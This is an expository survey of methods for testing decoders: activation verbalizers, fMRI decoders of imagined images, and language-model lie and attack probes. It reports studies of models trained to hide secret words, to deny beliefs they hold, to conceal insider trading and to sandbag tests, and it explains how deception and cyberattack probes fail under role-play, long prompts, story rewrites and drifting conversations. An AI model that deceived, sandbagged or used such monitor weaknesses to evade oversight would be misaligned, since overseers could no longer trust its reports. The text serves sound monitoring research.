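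**Natural language autoencoders** use two models. A verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The Gemma copying experiment used a verbalizer of this kind. Reconstruction adds a check that the other designs lack, because a description that leaves out most of the content should give a poor reconstruction. But a good reconstruction does not prove that every detail in the description is true, since an invented detail could have no effect on the result. A description that only repeated the input text might also give a good reconstruction, because the text largely determines the activation.

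### What the text alone gives away

An interpretability researcher usually has the text the subject model read, so a verbalizer is useful only if it reveals something that the text does not. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls this privileged information.

Li and colleagues examined a benchmark that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. The subject model processes a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the subject model's activations. For comparison, they gave the same text and question to an ordinary copy of the model, without the activations. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B, with the two verbalizers' scores averaged over the subject model's first 15 layers.

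| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation a star belongs to | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

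The best verbalizer and the text-only model tied at 0.64. On Mistral's Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 0.68 and LIT scored 0.61. Patchscopes did worst on both models, even though it produced a separate answer for each layer of the verbalizer and counted as correct if any of them contained the right word.

Despite the tie, LIT's results on Llama were significantly better for the two questions about athletes and significantly worse for food. Its advantage on athletes could come from the subject's activations or from LIT's additional training in answering questions.

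LIT never saw the text, so despite these results, it must have learned which country was involved from the activations. Given activations from the wrong text, it would presumably name the wrong currency, and its equivalent of neural dependence would be high. But it may have learned only "United States" from the activations and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge, much as a diffusion model supplies the details of a giraffe.

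Li and colleagues tested whether this was possible by training a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used the activations of all tokens, Llama matched or beat LIT on four of the six questions. On the other two, both about athletes, it scored 0.58 and 0.76, compared with 0.66 and 0.84 for LIT. So the activations contained enough of the text to explain most of LIT's success.

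They also created cases in which the verbalizer had information that the subject lacked. The verbalizer tended to use that information in its answers. For someone auditing the subject, this is worse than a blank answer because it attributes the information to a model that doesn't have it.

### Secrets that are not in the text

A fair test needs content that is in the subject but not in the text. Training can put such content into the subject's weights. Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in 2025, and their best answer to the text-only objection is their finding that oracles could recover information trained into a subject, including information absent from the input text.

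Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) provide similar evidence in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained 20 versions of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B to play a game with one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Some versions gave hints without saying the word, and others refused to discuss it. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen then read the activations at the tokens of each version's reply.

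The oracle named the exact word 93 percent of the time with the versions that gave hints. This figure alone proves little, since a person might guess "moon" from a good hint. Recovery also remained strong when these versions wrote controlled or uninformative text, which is better evidence because such text gave a reader few clues. Recovery was weaker for the versions trained to refuse.

Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles on the activations of the secret-keeping versions themselves. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" version to become especially good at finding "leaf". It became worse. These are the results for versions that gave hints and had trained only on the game:

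| What the oracle trained on | Exact word recovered | Word or close meaning recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A version hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle when the oracle failed to output it, and the researchers traced the failure to the middle and later layers, which produce the oracle's answer. One plausible explanation is that "leaf" was present in nearly every training example, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

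All the oracles did worse on the versions trained to refuse, and the differences between oracles were smaller. The test covered only five words and one family of models, so we don't know how common such blind spots are. They are a different failure from spurious reconstruction, and testing with null signals will not reveal them, because an oracle that never outputs "leaf" will not output it on mismatched activations either. To detect a blind spot, the researcher has to plant known content in the subject and check that it appears in the verbalizer's output. Running a probe alongside the verbalizer also helps, because it can show that the content was present.

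### Neural dependence for a verbalizer: an invented example

Suppose a researcher trains 100 copies of a model, each with its own secret word. The words come from ten categories, such as fruit, tools and musical instruments, with ten words in each. Every copy writes the same sentence about a painting, and a verbalizer describes the activations in answer to the question "What object does this model have in mind?" Another language model scores each description from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the secret word. All the numbers here are made up.

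| What the verbalizer receives | Average score for the correct word |
|---|---|
| Activations from the right copy | 70 |
| Activations from a copy with another word in the same category | 58 |
| Activations from any other copy | 30 |
| The text and question, without activations | 28 |

Descriptions of unrelated subjects, such as the weather, score 10, which serves as chance. The real score is therefore 60 points above chance. Using any other copy as the null gives

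$$\Lambda = 70 - 30 = 40, \qquad \tilde{\Lambda} = \frac{40}{60} \approx 0.67$$

and using another word in the same category gives

$$\Lambda = 70 - 58 = 12, \qquad \tilde{\Lambda} = \frac{12}{60} = 0.20$$

Of the 60 points, 20 remain when the activations come from any other copy. The verbalizer gets these mostly by describing a plausible object, prompted by the question. Another 28 depend on the category, and only 12 depend on the particular word. So if the verbalizer describes "a small, sour green citrus fruit, probably a lime", it may be reliable that the object is a fruit, even though the verbalizer mostly invented the lime.

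The ratio depends on the chosen chance level. If the researcher used descriptions of random objects instead of the weather, chance might be 20, and the first $\tilde{\Lambda}$ would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 without any change in the verbalizer. Reporting the four scores along with the ratio is safer.

The text-only score of 28 shows that the sentence about the painting contains no clues to the answer, so the verbalizer's 42-point lead comes from the activations. If the prompt had said "Think about limes while you write", as in the copying experiments, the verbalizer's other scores might stay the same, but a model that read the whole prompt could score 95. Neural dependence would still be 0.67, but the researcher would have learned less from the verbalizer than from the prompt.

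A verbalizer that reports the correct answer to a sum such as 3² − 2 hasn't been shown to read the activations, because a text-only model can work out the answer too. The test would be more informative when the subject gets the sum wrong. If the verbalizer reports 8, the text-only model answers 7, and the subject later answers 8, the verbalizer probably read the subject's own calculation. Concept injection is a more controlled test. The researcher keeps the text identical and adds a vector for "lime" on some runs and "violin" on others. The text-only model's answers can then differ only by random variation, so a verbalizer that reliably tells the two apart must be using the activations.

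## Testing a decoder outside the conditions it was trained in

A decoder can use the signal, succeed on new examples, and still fail when the conditions change. Researchers usually need decoders to work in conditions they can't train on. For example, most decoders for imagined pictures are trained on recordings of people looking at pictures, because recordings of people imagining them are scarce. Similarly, probes for lying are mostly trained on lies that researchers told a model to tell. Nobody has a dataset of the lies that would matter most, which are those a capable model would tell to hide a goal of its own.

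### From seen objects to imagined ones

Reddy and colleagues (2010) trained and tested decoders in every combination of seeing and imagining. Participants looked at or imagined tools, food, faces and buildings, so chance accuracy was 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues list the results. Accuracy was 67 percent for a decoder trained and tested on seen objects, and 50 percent for one trained and tested on imagined objects. Decoders trained in one condition and tested in the other scored 47 percent in one direction and 52 percent in the other, about the same as the decoder trained and tested on imagined objects.

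In retinotopic cortex, the early visual areas laid out like a map of the visual field, only the decoder trained and tested on seen objects beat chance. Zhang and colleagues take this as one sign that early visual areas represent imagined objects differently. But a decoder trained on imagery failed there too, so these areas may have carried too little information about imagined objects for any decoder to work. The task could explain this, since thinking of a hammer doesn't require much detail. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* suggests that early visual cortex might become involved only when people have to imagine fine detail.

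Transfer can also work for finer distinctions than the one between tools and faces. Kaplan and colleagues describe an experiment by Stokes and colleagues in which a decoder trained on seeing the letters X and O could tell which letter people were imagining. In a follow-up, this worked even when the decoder had trained on letters at several places in the visual field, so it was probably detecting shape rather than position.

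Horikawa and Kamitani (2015), in *Generic Decoding of Seen and Imagined Objects using Hierarchical Visual Features*, tested whether decoders trained on seen objects also work on imagined objects from new categories. Five people looked at 1,200 photographs from 150 categories, and the researchers trained decoders to predict features of each photograph from fMRI. The features came from computer vision systems and ranged from simple edges to whole objects. The test used 50 other categories. The researchers could identify objects from these new categories by comparing the predicted features with the average features of 15,372 categories.

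Participants saw pictures from the 50 test categories and, in separate trials, imagined objects from them for 15 seconds with their eyes closed. Without the test on seen pictures, a failure on imagined leopards could have come from either the new category or the imagining. The decoders worked in both tests but were less accurate for imagined objects, for which they did best with middle- and high-level features and with brain areas beyond the earliest ones. The cue for what to imagine was a word printed in red among the 50 category names. The decoders had not trained on that display, but a region that processes meaning might respond to the word "leopard" much as it does to a picture of one.

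### How much accuracy survives

The NSD-Imagery dataset allows a comparison of several decoders. Its participants had taken part in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which supplied the decoders' training data. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) describes the task, in which participants saw a letter and vividly imagined the item that went with it. The items were six simple shapes, six natural scenes and six concept words. Human raters judged the reconstructions against ones made from random brain activity, with a chance level of 50 percent.

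A decoder called MindEye2 fell from 83.05 percent on seen pictures to 56.96 percent on imagined content. MIRAGE fell only from 84.22 to 78.30. To compare such drops across tests with different chance levels, Zhang and colleagues use a retention ratio, the share of above-chance performance that survives the change:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{chance}}}{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{chance}}}$$

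For MindEye2 this is 6.96 / 33.05 = 0.21, and for MIRAGE it is 28.30 / 34.22 = 0.83.

These ratios are not quite fair because the imagery averages include the concept words, which have no counterpart among the seen stimuli. The last two columns below average only the scores for shapes and scenes.

| Decoder | Seen | Imagined, all items | $R$ | Imagined, shapes and scenes | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
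| MIRAGE | 84.22% | 78.30% | 0.83 | 78.56% | 0.83 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.13% | 73.95% | 0.79 | 75.45% | 0.84 |
| MindEye1 | 84.29% | 73.00% | 0.67 | 76.65% | 0.78 |
| iCNN (Shen and colleagues' older method) | 74.52% | 66.15% | 0.66 | 68.43% | 0.75 |
| MindEye2 | 83.05% | 56.96% | 0.21 | 57.52% | 0.23 |

The correction helps MindEye1 most. About a third of its apparent drop came from doing badly on concept words. MindEye2 barely changes. Its accuracy on simple shapes fell from 75.54 percent to 50.21 percent, which is chance level.

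NSD-Imagery concludes that simple linear decoders, and decoders that combine image and text features, transferred better from seen to imagined pictures than complex ones did. Plausibly, this is because a linear decoder handles weaker signals predictably. If imagining produces the same pattern as seeing at half the strength, the decoder's output is half as large but points in the same direction. A large neural network's output may not keep its direction when the input is weaker than any in its training data. The network may also have learned to use fine details that are missing when a picture is imagined.

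The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. MIRAGE's scores come from its developers' own report and the others from the NSD-Imagery report, so small differences between MIRAGE and the rest could reflect different raters or procedures. This problem doesn't affect MindEye2's collapse, because the scores for the main decoders it is compared with come from the same report. But the evidence against complex decoders comes mostly from MindEye2. MindEye1 is also a large network, yet it beats the linear Brain-Diffuser on imagined pictures when concept words are excluded. On natural scenes, those two and MIRAGE score within a point of each other. Another linear decoder, by Takagi and Nishimoto, performed at chance even on seen pictures. The decoders also differ in their features and image generators. A proper test would keep both fixed and change only the step that translates brain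 activity into features.

The ratio also depends on the measure. MIRAGE keeps 0.83 of its margin with human raters but 0.47 of its pixel correlation, so it preserves the general content of the pictures better than their layout. If the original score is close to chance, as with Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless.

### A weaker signal or a changed code

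A decoder could lose accuracy on imagery because the brain produces the same patterns more faintly or because it uses different patterns. Fainter patterns call for more averaging or better recordings, while different patterns call for a new decoder, or for one that relies only on what imagery shares with the training condition.

An example with two voxels shows why the drop in accuracy is inconclusive by itself. Suppose each voxel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Seeing a lime produces an average response of (1, 0), and seeing a tangerine produces (−1, 0). The best decoder uses only voxel 1 and is right 84 percent of the time.

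If imagining halves the response, an imagined lime produces (0.5, 0), and the decoder is right 69 percent of the time. Now suppose that imagining is just as strong as seeing but shifts most of the response to voxel 2, so that a lime produces (0.5, 0.87). The decoder still sees 0.5 in voxel 1 and is again right 69 percent of the time. The two cases come apart only when the researcher trains a second decoder on imagery and tests it in both conditions:

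| Trained on | Tested on | Weaker signal | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 84% | 84% |
| Seen | Imagined | 69% | 69% |
| Imagined | Imagined | 69% | 84% |
| Imagined | Seen | 84% | 69% |

In Reddy and colleagues' results, training on imagery did not bring accuracy on imagery back to 67 percent, as it could have if the code had changed but kept its full strength. This suggests a weaker signal. But if the signal were only weaker, a decoder trained on imagery should do as well on seen objects as one trained on seen objects, and neither cross-decoding score exceeded 52 percent. The code may have partly changed, or the imagery data may have been too noisy to fit good weights, a possibility the table leaves out because it assumes unlimited training data. A researcher could test the noise explanation by adding noise to the seen trials until decoding within perception also falls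 to 50 percent, then repeating the comparison.

The researcher can get further evidence by measuring the distance between every pair of patterns in each condition and comparing the distances across conditions. A weaker signal shrinks all the distances by the same factor, so a lime stays closer to a tangerine than to a hammer. If the order of the distances changes, the code has been reorganised. Matching distances don't guarantee that a decoder will transfer, however, because rotating all the patterns together leaves every distance unchanged. In the example, the lime and tangerine patterns are 2 units apart both when seen and under the changed code. If the distances match but the decoder fails to transfer, this suggests that the patterns have kept their arrangement but lie along new directions.

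These comparisons usually start from features the researcher chose, such as whether an object is alive. *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex* warns that the brain may instead represent something correlated with the chosen feature.

A decoder may also fail because the researcher tests it at the wrong moment. *Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception* used MEG to compare responses to faces and houses. When people saw a picture, the two categories became distinguishable after 73 milliseconds, and accuracy peaked at about 90 percent after 153 milliseconds. When people imagined one, the first reliable difference came 540 milliseconds after the cue, and accuracy peaked at only about 60 percent, more than a second after the cue. A decoder trained on the early response to a picture and tested at the same delay during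 imagery would do no better than chance. Researchers therefore train at each time point and test at all the others. They may also have to look at a different aspect of the signal, such as the alpha rhythm. *Visual Imagery and Perception Share Neural Representations in the Alpha Frequency Band* reports shared patterns in that rhythm for seeing and imagining twelve objects. For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to test a probe at every layer and at several token positions.

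### The same neurons, but fewer of them

Recordings from single neurons can show what a weaker fMRI signal consists of. The paper behind the Caltech experiment described earlier is *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex* by Wadia and colleagues. About 80 percent of the visually responsive neurons they recorded used what they call an axis code. Each object is a point in a space of image features, and each neuron has a preferred direction in that space. The neuron's firing rate rises steadily with the object's position along that direction:

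$$r_i = a_i \cdot f + b_i$$

where $f$ is the object's list of features, $a_i$ is the preferred direction of neuron $i$, and $b_i$ is its baseline.

Wadia and colleagues found that 43 of 107 neurons became active again during imagery. These neurons still followed the directions measured during viewing, which is good evidence of a shared code. Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) quotes Wadia as saying that they responded with roughly equal strength in both conditions.

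The signal might be weaker during imagery because fewer neurons take part, not because each responds less. A voxel's response pools many neurons, so it can't distinguish the two cases. If 40 percent of the neurons respond fully and the rest not at all, the voxel's response is 40 percent as large, just as it would be if every neuron responded at 40 percent. The difference matters for a decoder that reads individual neurons, which would fail if it gave most weight to neurons that stay silent during imagery, even though the others still carry information about the object. Wadia and colleagues could also easily tell from the recordings whether a person was viewing or imagining, so the two states aren't identical despite the shared code.

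Other neurons do change their code. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, recorded from face-responsive areas of the monkey brain. In two of these areas, the neurons' preferred directions were different for familiar faces, but only late in the response. A decoder fitted to the early response to unfamiliar faces would therefore gradually become wrong during the response to a familiar one, even though the same neurons still represented a face. The clearest human parallel is the aphantasia experiment mentioned earlier, where imagined content could be decoded but its patterns did not resemble those from seeing.

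### Other people and other models

A decoder fitted to one person usually fails on another, because no two brains have the same voxels. Researchers can partly correct for this by showing both people the same pictures and looking for the rotation that best turns one person's patterns into the other's:

$$\hat{Q} = \underset{Q^{\top}Q = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert X_a Q - X_b\rVert^2$$

Matching rows of $X_a$ and $X_b$ contain the two people's responses to the same picture. The researcher applies $\hat{Q}$ to new recordings from person $a$ and passes the result to the decoder fitted to person $b$. There is good evidence that methods based on this idea, such as hyperalignment, work for seen pictures.

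For imagined pictures, the method assumes that a rotation fitted while two people look at pictures still holds when they imagine them. That may be false if imagining changes the neural code. Zhang and colleagues found no published study that scored the same decoder on imagery with and without alignment. They also note that alignment could push faint imagery patterns towards whatever the decoder reads with the most confidence, and they recommend running the null-signal controls after alignment rather than before.

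The same problem arises between two language models, since dimension 300 of one model's residual stream doesn't correspond to dimension 300 of the other's. Researchers usually avoid it by training a new probe for each model. When they report that a result holds across models, they normally mean that the same training method works on each model, not that a single probe works on all of them.

### One probe for many kinds of deception

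Most experiments on transfer in language models concern deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained the basic probe on pairs of prompts. One prompt instructs the model to be honest and the other instructs it to be deceptive, and both continue with the same factual statement. The probe learns to identify from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. The experiments then test whether the probe detects a model that deceives for other reasons.

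Studies usually report the result as an AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the basic probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. Its average AUROC was 0.689. The team then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, including pairs aimed at 16 types of deception such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. The single probe that did best on a validation set raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

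The second gain is partly due to selection, because the team chose each probe using the same data it was scored on. Two other tests suggest that much of the gain is real. When the team chose a probe on half of a dataset, that probe ranked first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. In artificial datasets each built around one type of deception, the matching probe beat the basic one in 12 of 16 cases. But it ranked in the top three in only 8 of the 16, so the types overlap a good deal.

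The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7 percent for the choice of layer and 2.5 percent for the choice of factual statements. These shares depend on how much each choice varied, and the team tried only three layers. A wider search would probably have made the layer look more important. Still, the share for instructions was almost the same in Llama 3.3 70B, at 71.0 percent.

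Probes trained directly on each dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. If those probes were detecting deception, the reasoning from the two-voxel table rules out a weak signal. But they could have learned a template instead, so their scores are an upper limit on how well a general deception probe could do.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked more closely at what goes wrong when a probe is used outside its training conditions. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other situations, in which the model might conceal insider trading in a report, deny the trading when questioned, or deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging).

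They described the activations by their 100 main directions of variation in the role-playing data. Then they searched for a small set of directions on which a probe could train on role-play and still work elsewhere. Sets of 8 to 15 directions were enough:

| Test situation | All of the activations | Directions chosen by a language model | Directions chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
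| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on the third situation, leaving little room for improvement. The last column shows what is possible, but a researcher could not achieve it in practice because the search used labelled examples of the situation it was meant to generalise to. The method in the middle column needed no such examples. A language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest along each direction, described the contrast, and judged how well it would carry over to other situations. This closed 78 percent of the gap for the insider trading report and 25 percent for sandbagging.

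So at least part of the code was the same in role-play and in insider trading. The ordinary probe failed because it also gave weight to directions that worked only in role-play. A probe can also fail when its directions are chosen because they separate honest from deceptive responses in the new situation. Yoo and Skapars chose directions this way for sandbagging and fitted the weights on role-play. The probe did worse than chance, probably because some directions had opposite meanings in the two datasets.

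### From short prompts to a million tokens

Probes can fail on long prompts almost entirely because the signal is weaker. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.69 percent of short attacks and 99.13 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code.

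This happens because the score for a prompt is the average over its tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that score +4 each, and harmless tokens score −0.5. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.75, which clearly indicates an attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.4998, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, even though the 50 attack tokens have the same scores.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem and creates another. If one harmless token in 100,000 happens to score above 4, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine of them. Kramár and colleagues saw both failures, and found that averaging over ten neighbouring tokens and then taking the highest average avoided them:

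| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 scores combined | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Trained on long prompts as well | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The last probe took 22 times the resources to train. The ten-token probe nearly matched it without training on any long prompts, so the model must represent "attack" similarly in short and long prompts.

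That probe handled some other changes less well. It missed 26.25 percent of attacks that built up over several turns and 42.46 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, but only 2.41 percent of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. A single average over these conditions would hide the high miss rates for the kinds of attack an attacker would choose.

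### Lies on instruction and lies from training

A model can lie because it was prompted to or because it was trained to. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether lie detectors transfer from prompted lies to trained ones. They point out that a working detector can fail such a test because training may change what the model believes. If training a model to say that the sky is green also convinces it that the sky is green, its answer is false but not a lie. In seven existing families of models trained to deceive, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

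Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models. One set held a hidden belief about the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, such a model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and chose feminine endings. When asked directly, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user's gender, then denied knowing it. The researchers kept only trials in which the written reasoning showed the belief, and checked that the belief also influenced behaviour on new tasks.

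The researchers compared three detectors that don't use the model's reasoning. The first was the basic honest-or-deceptive probe. For the second, called Did-You-Lie, they asked the model whether it had just lied and applied a probe to its answer. For the third, they asked unrelated yes-or-no questions and measured how confidently the model answered. They trained each detector afresh on every model, so none failed merely because training had altered the model after the detector was fitted. The table shows median scores on prompted lies and trained lies, and the retention ratios calculated from them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, using a fixed cut-off.

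| Detector | AUROC | $R$ | Balanced accuracy | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic probe | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 → 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 → 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.00 |

The basic probe lost almost all of its margin in balanced accuracy but kept 61 percent of its margin in AUROC. It still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the cut-off was now in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the cut-off so that 1 percent of ordinary chat responses would count as lies. This shift in the baseline is a third cause of failure. It is the easiest to repair if the researcher has some examples from the new condition, but a researcher monitoring for lies may have none.

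To test whether training had caused the poor results, the team used a prompt to produce the hidden gender belief instead. The basic probe and the unrelated questions also did badly on this version, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether it was trained or prompted. Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training weakened it. This comparison is a good model for other transfer tests because it changes one thing at a time.

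A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, but the researchers had selected those trials because the reasoning revealed the belief.

### Scores below chance

A weaker signal can bring a probe's AUROC down to 0.5 but not below it. A score well under 0.5 means the probe is picking up a real signal whose relationship to the labels has reversed.

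von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, produced many such scores. They had three models answer questions in the role of, for example, a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of George Orwell's Oceania. The same models also answered truthfully as ordinary assistants. The team counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant says, which is debatable for a model playing a part, but a user could be misled either way.

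On the original responses from Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character and every true one followed the assistant's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the team placed both answers after the character's prompt, one version of the basic probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and Did-You-Lie fell from 0.901 to 0.328, while two others barely changed.

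A further test separated truthfulness from following instructions. The prompt asked the model to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the researchers supplied either a correct answer in the wrong brackets or a wrong answer in square brackets. Nearly every existing probe scored far below 0.5, rating the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful. In most training data, honest answers also follow the prompt's instructions, and the probes had not learned to distinguish honesty from following instructions.

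The team trained a new probe on data that included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, so that obeying meant answering falsely. It scored 0.976 with the characters and 1.0 on the brackets. The bracket result is unsurprising because the team designed the training data to remove that confusion, but the characters were new to the probe. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie passed all three of the team's tests for known confusions almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 with the characters.

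### Drift over a conversation

The conditions can change even while a probe is in use. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and read the activations at the answer. Then they repeated this at later points in a conversation and added up the differences between the probe's scores $\phi$ for the factual answer $a^+$ and the other one $a^-$:

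$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual. The margin turned negative as soon as the prompt announced "opposite day" and gave two examples. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, much as von Klinski and colleagues added instructions to answer wrongly.

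The improved probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it discussed the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed positive for general science questions. If the model had switched to a different code for factuality, the probe should have failed on the science questions too. More likely, the code stayed the same and the model applied it differently to certain claims. Its answers also changed, with accuracy on the chakra questions falling from 77.8 percent to zero, while accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

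The cause seems to be the role the model is playing. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Replaying another model's lines had a similar effect, so the model didn't have to write the conversation itself. A science-fiction story on the same subject changed the margin much less. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models may miss it.

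Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so we don't know whether their probe would still work in a long conversation. The chakra conversation is the better test of the two, because whether a language model is conscious is less certain than whether the Earth is flat.

### A transfer test plan

The following plan is for a probe that is meant to detect lies, but it would suit most decoders.

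1. **List the differences between training and use.** For lies, these include the type of lie, whether a prompt or training caused it, the character the model is playing, the length of the text and the stage of the conversation.
2. **Hold out whole conditions.** Leave out one type of lie entirely, train on the others, and rotate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores its probes on lie types absent from their training. It had data on all three of those types for Llama but on only one for Gemma, so a summary across models should say which conditions each model is missing.
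3. **Change one thing at a time, then several together.** If a probe fails on trained lies about gender, run prompted lies about gender before blaming the training.
4. **Train a second probe in the new condition and test both probes in both conditions.** Match the number of training examples. Give the second probe the text-only and template controls too, or its high score may come from a shortcut.
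5. **Set the cut-off in advance and leave it alone.** Report accuracy at that cut-off as well as the AUROC.
6. **Include questions that the change should not affect.** General science questions served this purpose in the conversation experiment.
7. **Keep at least one condition sealed until the end.** If examples from a condition helped to choose the layer, the directions or the instructions, its score is an upper limit.

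The report should give the raw scores for every condition, including the worst, along with the retention ratio. Its confidence intervals should reflect the number of conditions as well as the number of examples. The pattern of results then suggests what to do next:

| Result in the new condition | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained there fails too | Little or no signal at that layer or token | Other layers and tokens, or less averaging |
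| A probe trained there works, but the old one is near chance | A changed code, or an old probe that relied on details of its training data | More varied training data, or fewer directions |
| The old probe is well below chance | The probe follows something that now opposes the label | Training examples in which the two disagree |
| The old probe ranks well but its decisions are wrong | A shifted baseline | A new cut-off |
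| Only some topics fail | The model treats those claims differently | Separate checks for each topic, repeated during the conversation |

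## Testing whether the system uses the decoded content and can change it

A decoder can pass every test described so far and still read information that the system never uses. For example, a probe may correctly detect "lime" in a model's activations even if later layers don't use that information. Researchers can look for a link between the decoded content and behaviour, but a more direct test is to change the content and see whether the behaviour changes too. They can also test whether the person or model can change the content on request.

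### The decoder's dictum

Many brain-imaging studies assume that if information can be decoded from brain activity, the brain represents it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. Under their fairly undemanding definition, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and plays a role in the system because of that information.

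People usually defend the dictum with the argument given earlier for linear decoders, that a downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum. On this view, the decoder stands in for the brain's own readout, so the brain should be able to use whatever the decoder can find.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear decoder will use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses the same one. In one fMRI study they cite, decoders classified visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and 65 percent from V5/MT+. Ranking areas by accuracy would therefore have wrongly identified V1, rather than V5/MT+, as the area specialised for motion. Failed decoding can also mislead. In part of the monkey brain, fMRI decoders could not tell faces apart by identity, but recordings from single neurons showed that the area strongly represented identity.

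Part of this objection applies only to brain imaging, because neurons don't receive voxels as input, whereas the next layer of a language model receives the same residual stream as the probe. But even with a perfect recording, decoding does not show which code a system uses.

Suppose a system stores a decimal digit in ten units, $d_0$ to $d_9$. The unit for the current digit is 1 and the others are 0. Four weighted sums then give the digit's binary code:

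$$b_8 = d_8 + d_9, \qquad b_4 = d_4 + d_5 + d_6 + d_7$$

$$b_2 = d_2 + d_3 + d_6 + d_7, \qquad b_1 = d_1 + d_3 + d_5 + d_7 + d_9$$

For the digit 6, the decoders give 0110. They are correct for every digit, although nothing in the system works in binary. Conversely, if the system stored the four binary digits, the rule $b_4 + b_2 - b_8 - b_1 > 1.5$ would detect the digit 6 and no other.

Testing the decoder on digits left out of its training data would help distinguish the two systems. In the ten-unit system, a decoder trained without 6s would have no basis for choosing a weight for $d_6$, so it would fail on 6s. In the binary system it could succeed, because the same four units represent every digit. The researcher would learn more about the format of the code, but still not whether any later step uses it.

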